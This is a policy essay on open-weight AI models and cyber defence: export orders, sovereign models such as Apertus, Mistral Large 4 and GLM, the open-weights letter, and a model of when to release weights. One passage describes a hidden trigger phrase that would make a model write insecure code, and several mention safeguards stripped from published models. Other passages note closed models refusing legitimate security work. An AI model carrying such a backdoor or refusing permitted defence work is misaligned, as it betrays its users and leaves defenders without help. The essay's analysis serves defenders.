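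A future order could hurt foreigners more and last longer. The June order also cut off American customers, who had reason to complain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 Sol at first to partners the government approved, and that lawyers dispute whether export controls can govern access to a model at all.

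### Apertus, a public model

Switzerland had started work on its own model well before the order. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), anyone can download the weights and inspect the training data and code, and the license allows commercial use. Apertus is therefore open source in the strict sense, unlike GLM-5.2.

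Having the hardware led Switzerland to build a model. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, it made the decision after opening Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia chips. Training took several months on more than 4,000 of the chips, and the electricity alone cost over a million francs. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), notes that Switzerland was lucky to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export.

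Andrei Kucharavy, the security lead for Apertus, says in Swissinfo's *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that the model can find vulnerabilities, suggest patches and analyze logs to reconstruct an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for that last task. Kucharavy gives no test scores, and he adds that the developers did not design Apertus for cybersecurity and that it still has considerable limitations. One reason for doubt is that reconstructing an attack takes many steps, and Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on Apertus, says it does not yet match other open-weight models at such work.

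Binaghi's colleague Federico Magnolfi estimates that at launch Apertus was around two years behind the best American models, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The leading open models trail the best American ones by months, so Apertus must also have been more than a year behind them. Version 1.5, from July 2026, added images and audio and improved reasoning, and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, found the new version better but has not yet used Apertus for a client.

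Some of the gap is deliberate. The developers trained Apertus on public data they could lawfully use and show to others, while commercial laboratories also use licensed and undisclosed material. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with private frontier models.

### Mistral Large 4, a company's model

The French company Mistral does want to compete. On October 6, 2026, it opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on its own service, where it monitored use and blocked malicious requests. It also gave selected security companies and state authorities a separate channel for testing the model's cyber abilities, much as Z.ai did before publishing GLM-5.3. Mistral published the weights on October 29.

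| | Apertus | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Swiss universities and public supercomputing center | French company | Chinese company |
| What is public | Weights, training data, code | Weights | Weights |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Free to use and adapt, but selling it as a service needs a separate license | MIT |
| Parameters | 70 billion | About 1 trillion | 753 billion |
| Training chips | Over 4,000 from Nvidia | 3,800 from Nvidia, a newer type | Chinese-made, reportedly |
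| Standing at release | About two years behind the best US models | Best Western open-weight model, by Mistral's account, but behind Chinese ones | Top open-weight model on a widely used index |

Mistral promotes the model partly as protection against being cut off. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, says in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that customers have complained of having little or no access to closed models for defending themselves. His colleague Pierre Stock adds that a model is much harder to cut off once copies of its weights are all over the internet.

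The evidence for the model's cyber skill comes from Mistral. Gerke's *Large 4* reports that the model solved 18 of 19 hacking exercises in 40 minutes, compared with 16 for GLM-5.2. A difference of two exercises could be chance, and the stronger GLM-5.3 had been public since August. Mistral also reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, but that figure applies only to the model as published.

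Apertus and Mistral Large 4 used similar numbers of chips but got very different results. Mistral's chips were newer, and the company did not restrict itself to data it could publish. It also had more money, and raised €3 billion in September. The drawback for governments is that Mistral can change the license for its next model or stop publishing weights. Apertus, as a public Swiss project, avoids that risk, but it competes with other research for time on Alps, and its community lead admits that people dispute its share of that time.

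### Defenses that keep running, and models that fit

To keep a defense running, a government needs a capable model on machines it controls and people who know how to use it. The model does not have to be the best one. The compressed versions of Mistral Large 4 run on four to eight top Nvidia chips, and a server with that many costs several hundred thousand dollars. A national cybersecurity agency can afford one, but most hospitals cannot, so the agency would probably have to run the model for them.

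Siddharth Yadav, of the think tank ORF Middle East, argues that building on open models is the realistic choice for most states. When he wrote, few organizations in the Global South had access to the restricted American programs, and he doubts that anyone can draw up a list of approved defenders that includes the next victim. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta, he writes, would have to respond to an attack with whatever tools are publicly available. Anthropic has since opened its lower tier to anyone with a paid account, which weakens his point about the list, but an order like June's could still override an approval.

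Hardware is a weak point in this plan. A state that runs an open model on a rented American cloud can lose access to that cloud. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* describes a French alternative with 18,000 chips, but they are designed by Nvidia, an American company. The US government cannot easily stop chips that are already installed, though it can block a state from buying more. The model would also become outdated. If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, a state would still have GLM-5.3, but within a year attackers with access to newer models would have better tools.

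Apertus has done best when adapted to local needs, which takes far less computing than training a model. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, including the personal papers its migration office handles, without sending them to a commercial provider. AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo, who works there, told Swissinfo that the organization chose Apertus because researchers can find out exactly what data went into it. He added that full openness lowers performance because it rules out some data.

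### Why shared weights do not give equal speed

Catching up with the leaders is much harder. When agents do much of the research, the pace depends on how many agents and experiments a laboratory can run. Each agent occupies part of a machine, and each experiment needs additional chips. Two countries with the same model weights have equally skilled agents, but one may be able to run far more of them.

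This illustration uses invented numbers. A leading company has 1 million chips and a small state has 10,000, about the size of Alps. Ten such states could pool 100,000. All of them use the same open model. Half their chips run two agents each and the other half run experiments. The last two columns show one year's progress relative to the leader's under two assumptions. In one, the pace of research rises in proportion to the number of agents. In the other, a hundred times as many agents work only ten times as fast, because they repeat each other's work and wait for results.

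| Illustrative example | Chips | Agents | Year's progress if pace is proportional | Year's progress with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small state | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 days | 1.2 months |
| Ten states together | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 months | 3.8 months |
| Leading company | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

Even on the generous assumption, the small state falls almost 11 months further behind each year if it relies on its own research. Downloading open models helps it far more, because if they keep trailing the leader by about five months, each new release brings the state back to that distance, whatever its own agents have achieved. It is therefore better off using its chips for problems that nobody else will solve, such as those involving its own languages and the software that runs its power grid.

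The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If agents triple the leaders' pace, a five-month lag covers as much progress as 15 months did before.

A country with good scientists can nevertheless do better than its chip count suggests, because people still choose the research questions. Z.ai also produced GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 through further training alone, and Mistral has come close to the Chinese open models with 3,800 chips. A middle power that starts from published weights could do the same in a field it chooses, though the leaders can use the same methods on more machines.

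### Who expects anyone to catch up

The optimists are mostly talking about China. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months, and the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos thinks Chinese laboratories may have better models that they have not released. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replies that American companies have the most chips and data. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese chips can produce a leading open model, but not that they match Nvidia's.

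Smaller states have a weaker case for building frontier models. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, even Europe is unlikely to build them in the near term. Meta will spend $125 billion on equipment and buildings this year, more than Germany's defense budget, and its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral's record funding round is about 3% of that amount. The commentary still recommends that Europe try while also working closely with American companies, because either course alone would leave it exposed. Yadav is more hopeful because he thinks the frontier may end up outside the United States, but he advises building defenses on open models, which does not require catching up.

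### Relying on Chinese weights

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a state that adopts them to escape American control becomes dependent on China. This dependence is milder in some respects, because the Chinese government cannot switch off GLM-5.3 on a Kenyan government server. But nobody outside China decides whether the model will have a successor or whether the successor's weights will be public.

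A developer could also hide behavior in a model by training it to work normally until it meets a particular phrase, and then to overlook a certain flaw or write insecure code. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 3 million years. Having the weights helps, but no known method can rule out such a trigger in a model of this size. There seems to be no public evidence that GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 has one.

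Running the model on machines without an internet connection stops it from sending secrets out, but not from giving bad advice. A defender can reduce that risk by having people approve changes to important code and by having a second model from another country, such as Mistral Large 4 or even Apertus, check the results. Apertus also has the advantage of published training data, which would let outsiders look for planted examples. American closed models could hide the same behavior, and their customers cannot examine the weights.

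### Joint models and bargaining power

The AI Frontiers commentary proposes that European countries work with Britain, India, South Korea, Japan and Canada, and buy computing power together as four European countries did for the Eurofighter jet. Pooling would help, but in the example ten states together still make less than a third of the leader's progress. It could also be slow. The Eurofighter countries formed their consortium in 1986, and the plane entered service in 2003. A shared model would also need a rule that every member receives a copy of the weights, since otherwise the member hosting the servers could cut off the rest.

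The commentary also argues that Europe would gain bargaining power by hosting much of the computing capacity American laboratories use, because Washington would then hesitate to cut Europeans off. The laboratories are short of capacity, and Anthropic has agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent some. But the June order applied to people by nationality, so Europeans would have lost access to Fable 5 even if it had run in a French data center. Ghaffary and Eastland report that officials reversed the order once Anthropic had satisfied them about its safeguards, and do not mention foreign pressure. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more to bargain with, because advanced chips cannot be made without them, though withholding supplies would hurt their own industries.

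Sharing the work of testing is cheaper than sharing a model, and both Yadav and the AI Frontiers commentary recommend it. A joint team could check each new open model once for hidden triggers, weak safeguards in the members' languages, and defensive tasks it does well. Britain's AISI already does some of this, and it published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models within about a month of GLM-5.2's release.

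## The July 2026 open-weights letter and how to calculate when to release

In July 2026, the companies that build and host AI models began arguing publicly about whether governments should restrict open weights. Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against such models. On July 24, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Anthropic did not sign it.

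### What the signatories claim

The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. They add that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They ask the US government for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

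The claim about comparable models is reasonable, but it does not show that defenders need to download them, since PHP's developers and Mozilla worked with closed models. Hugging Face's case supports the signatories better, because closed models refused to help with its work. The claim about many teams repairing flaws looks weaker after October, when maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

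The letter had 77 signatories when it appeared, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. It now has more than 250, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and security companies such as CrowdStrike. Amazon joined a few days after the letter appeared, though the head of its cloud business said parts of it "need further definition", according to Capital Brief. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

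Most of the companies involved stand to gain from the position they took. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out servers that customers use to run open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, the White House adviser David Sacks warns that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI's interests are less clear because it sells closed models and has published open ones. It signed the letter, and three weeks later its president warned that strong open models would help attackers.

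### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered in a post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

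His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that it trains in secret. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

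Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to undergo safety testing before release. The signatories also accept legal action against unlawful copying, though they defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique.

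The main disagreement is about who gains from broad access. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to benefit as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where an attacker might need only widely available materials while a defense takes years. The slow vaccine trials of 2020 support his point about defense. He opposes a ban on open models as a category but wants each model tested to see who would gain, so his plan could presumably keep a particular model from being published.

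The plan depends on what tests can establish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state program develop weapons of mass destruction. An open developer in that position has to decide once, whereas a closed one can still adjust after release. Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

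### Saxe's case for defenders

A few weeks earlier, the security specialist Joshua Saxe had argued against restricting either open or closed models in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us less safe* (2026). He pointed out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also control the systems under attack, so they can check software with AI before they release it.

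Saxe thinks defenders have more to gain from AI because they are already losing. A skilled team can break into almost any organization with traditional methods, as companies find when they hire one to test their security, so AI adds little for that team. He also notes that tools for writing convincing fraudulent messages have been available for years without transforming crime.

He would give defenders monitored access to the strongest closed models, and he expects serious attackers to avoid monitored models. He also wants American laboratories to publish stronger open models, mostly because companies would otherwise let Chinese models run commands on their servers. He considers that a greater danger than the help American weights would give attackers.

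Events since July support part of Saxe's argument. Most of the confirmed PHP2Shell break-ins came through firewalls whose owners had left an administration page open to the internet, and exposed administration pages are first on his list of things to fix. But owners benefit from control over their systems only if they use it, and many owners of PHP servers did not install the fix. His point about skilled teams also leaves out unskilled attackers, who gain the most from a free model if experts can already get in anywhere.

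### A risk without a plan

Like Saxe, some AI safety writers accept that capable open models will keep spreading, but they are much more alarmed. They complain that laboratory leaders and forecasters describe defenses, such as filters and account bans, that work only for closed models.

Some forecasters answer that the best closed models will be so far ahead that governments can use them to neutralize threats from open ones. That would require a much longer lead than the measured one. Governments would also have to find dangerous users on private machines in every country, which would require something like Bostrom's surveillance system. Many of the same critics value open models as a check on concentrated power, so they would regard that system as a disaster too. They describe the problem well but offer no worked-out alternative either.

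### Marginal risk, and whose

Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies a year with existing tools and 110 after a new open model comes out. The marginal risk of that release, meaning the harm it adds, is 10 break-ins a year. If another developer releases an equally good model a week later, the marginal risk of the second release is close to zero, even though criminals still break into 110 companies a year.

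The second company can truthfully say that its release changes little, and so can the next. When OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss, they warned that these small changes can add up. James Zhang adds that people often cannot agree on the baseline, meaning what attackers could do without the model.

The baseline also differs between actors. A state agency may be able to steal a model, train its own or buy access through intermediaries, while a small hospital can do none of these. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a single-author preprint, builds a mathematical model on this difference. It is useful for showing what a developer would need to know to decide when to release.

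### Commey's model

A laboratory has already trained a model that can serve attack or defense. It can keep the model on its own service, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Commey considers three groups:

- Sophisticated attackers, who look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model.
- Opportunistic attackers, who mostly act only when access is easy.
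- Defenders spread across many organizations, who may also find substitutes, though often more slowly.

Each group has an acquisition rate, λ (lambda), which measures how quickly it gets an adequate substitute while the laboratory withholds the model. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. If the chance of getting a substitute stays constant over time, the probability that a group already has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the model raises that probability to 1. If the model is worth q to the group, the release adds

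q × (1 − (1 − e^(−λt))) = q × e^(−λt).

The release therefore adds little for a group that would probably have found a substitute anyway. This leads to Commey's main result, that if a model is equally useful to defenders and sophisticated attackers, publishing it adds more to the abilities of whichever side finds substitutes more slowly.

To decide whether to publish, the laboratory still has to multiply each group's gain by the harm it would cause or prevent, then add a penalty for irreversible losses, because published weights can't be withdrawn. Opportunistic attackers have a λ near zero, so they gain almost the model's full value.

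### Two examples with numbers

Both examples use a one-year horizon and set q to 1 for every group. The waits in the first example come from one of Commey's cases. The harm figures are invented: a full unit of ability lets defenders prevent 10 units of harm, sophisticated attackers cause 10 and opportunists cause 2, and permanence adds 1.

| | Withholding helps | Withholding hurts |
|---|---|---|
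| Sophisticated attackers' average wait for a substitute | 5 years (λ = 0.2) | 6 months (λ = 2) |
| Defenders' average wait | 8 months (λ = 1.5) | 2 years (λ = 0.5) |
| Ability that release adds for sophisticated attackers | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Ability that release adds for defenders | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Harm that defenders prevent | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Harm from sophisticated attackers | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Harm from opportunists | 2.0 | 2.0 |
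| Cost of permanence | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Net effect of release | −9.0 | +1.7 |

The first case might be a model with an ability that no rival has matched, from a developer that quickly approves defenders for access. Publishing it would mostly help attackers who had no other way to get it. In the second case, determined attackers already have other ways to get the model, but small defenders do not. Withholding it leaves those defenders without it for two years on average and barely slows the attackers.

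The second result is fragile. If opportunists caused 4 units of harm instead of 2, release would do more harm than good. The choice of one year also favors release, because at these rates defenders' gains exceed sophisticated attackers' gains by the most at about 11 months. After only three months, with the other numbers unchanged, defenders would prevent 8.8 units of harm and release would cause 9.1, because few of the attackers would have found a substitute by then.

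The model can also be more useful to one side. In another of Commey's cases, attackers substitute four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so release still adds slightly more to attackers' abilities than to defenders' (0.68 against 0.61).

In the extreme case where a sophisticated attacker already has an equivalent model, withholding a model can only keep it from opportunists and defenders. Anthropic made a similar argument about the June order against Fable 5.

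### How long a head start has to be

Commey also calculates when a head start for selected defenders is useful. They have to put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ (mu) and the head start lasts T years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)),

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, if both had unlimited time. The second part reduces it because the head start ends.

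If attackers need six months on average and defenders need five, a two-week head start like the one Z.ai gave its partners succeeds 8% of the time, and a five-month one succeeds 46% of the time. If defenders instead need only two weeks, the same head starts succeed 61% and 93% of the time. In these examples, fast repair with a short head start succeeds more often than slow repair with a long one. The formula treats all defenders as one, so it does not measure how many people the finished protection covers.

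### What the model leaves out

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In software, both usually get the same substitute on the same day, when somebody publishes the next open model. The outcome then depends on how fast each side uses it, which Commey tests by adding a delay between the download and effective use. With his standard numbers, immediate release with safeguards beats a head start for selected defenders only if defenders in general put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do. The unpatched PHP servers suggest that many defenders would not.

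The defenders' wait also depends on policy. Since Anthropic decided in October to let individual security workers apply for Defense Access, withholding harms defenders much less, provided that the model doesn't refuse their work and their access lasts. A foreign company that remembers the June cut-off might still count itself among the slow defenders.

Commey also treats access as all or nothing, though an open model may be able to sort logs but not adapt an exploit. His safeguarded release assumes that removable safeguards still deter casual users. They may at first, but once one skilled person removes them and publishes the modified model, as many have on Hugging Face, casual users no longer need that skill.

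Commey ran the full comparison on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a head start followed by release in 31.3%, a closed model in 18.3%, and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and when he widened the range of assumptions, the closed model was best almost as often as open weights with safeguards (32.3% against 33.4%).

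The result also depends on the assumed size of the ordinary benefits of openness, such as privacy, competition and local control. In his standard case, Commey sets them more than four times as high for open release with safeguards as for a closed model. The closed model won 31.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations that assumed the smallest advantage for open release, and 6.5% of the time in the quarter that assumed the largest.

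### What developers would have to measure

Nobody has measured the acquisition rates. Two other proposals ask developers for information that would help, although neither uses Commey's model.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with more openness for models that developers can show are safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download its weights, as with medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a sandbox without downloading them. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

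The developer would have to test the model against specific threats, such as help with a pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, and find out whether its safeguards survive retraining. The proposal leaves the thresholds to AI safety institutes and outside experts. Its weakest point is the middle tier, restricted download, because a researcher who leaked the weights would make them public.

James Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they test the model. In his master's project at Tsinghua University, he proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time. He reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that several did not describe an attacker. One of the most precise descriptions, from the company Magic, is of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.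 Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no such description.

The description of the attacker changes what a test result means. If a model completes an attack in 3% of attempts, someone who makes five attempts has a 14% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 100 has a 95% chance. A developer that allows five attempts per task and reports that the model usually fails has assumed a poor or impatient attacker, perhaps without meaning to.

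| Proposal | What the developer must find out |
|---|---|
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | What the model can do in specific threat scenarios, and whether safeguards survive changes to the weights |
| Attacker profiles (James Zhang) | Each attacker's skill, knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time, before testing |
| Who withholding delays (Commey) | How soon each group would get a substitute, how much use it would make of the model, and how fast defenders can install protection |

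The last row is the hardest to fill in, because attackers do not report when they obtain a model. The defenders' side is easier, because providers could publish how often they refuse legitimate security work and how long approval takes, and software projects could record how long they take to ship a fix after getting access. Commey also suggests that a developer should state in advance what would make it reconsider its decision, such as a rival's open release or a sharp fall in running costs.

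### American policy up to December 2026

Government rules on AI misuse mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, makes the largest developers explain how they manage risk. The federal government tests some models before release, but the program is voluntary and initially excluded American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American media, says that in August the program covered only closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though open ones could be added after a breakthrough. Excluding open models makes some sense while they trail closed ones, but unlike closed models, they can't be withdrawn after release.

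The White House supported American open models in principle in its 2025 AI plan, but left them off its August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

The administration has been hostile to Chinese open models but has not banned them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that it could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen American technology through distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not put any of the open-model companies on its trade blacklist for that reason. On November 16, it restricted China's remote use of advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). That is close to what Amodei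 asked for. If the restriction works, it will slow future Chinese open models for everyone who relies on them, including defenders and smaller states, but it cannot affect weights that are already public.

Officials have also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure might make companies more careful about what they install, but criminals would not comply. If a Chinese developer had hidden a trigger in its model, it could also use the notices to find companies running that model.

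The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, compares Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies later had to remove at great public expense. The committees found that Chinese open models are already widespread in the American economy and hard to track, and that no American open model competes with them on price and performance. They recommend building an American model that does and finding out where the Chinese models are running.

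The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, takes a similar position. According to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, it would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about those from foreign adversaries. Global Times is Chinese state media and calls this a double standard, but The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes the bill's purpose in the same way. Congress advanced the bill in early September, and there seems to be no report that it has become law.

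Promotion and warnings would give American laboratories little reason to publish their better models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving laboratories the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate on security, if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests. If those models were no stronger than GLM-5.3, attackers would gain little, because they already have GLM-5.3. Companies and agencies that refuse to run Chinese software would gain a model they could use. Commey's calculation most favors release in that situation.
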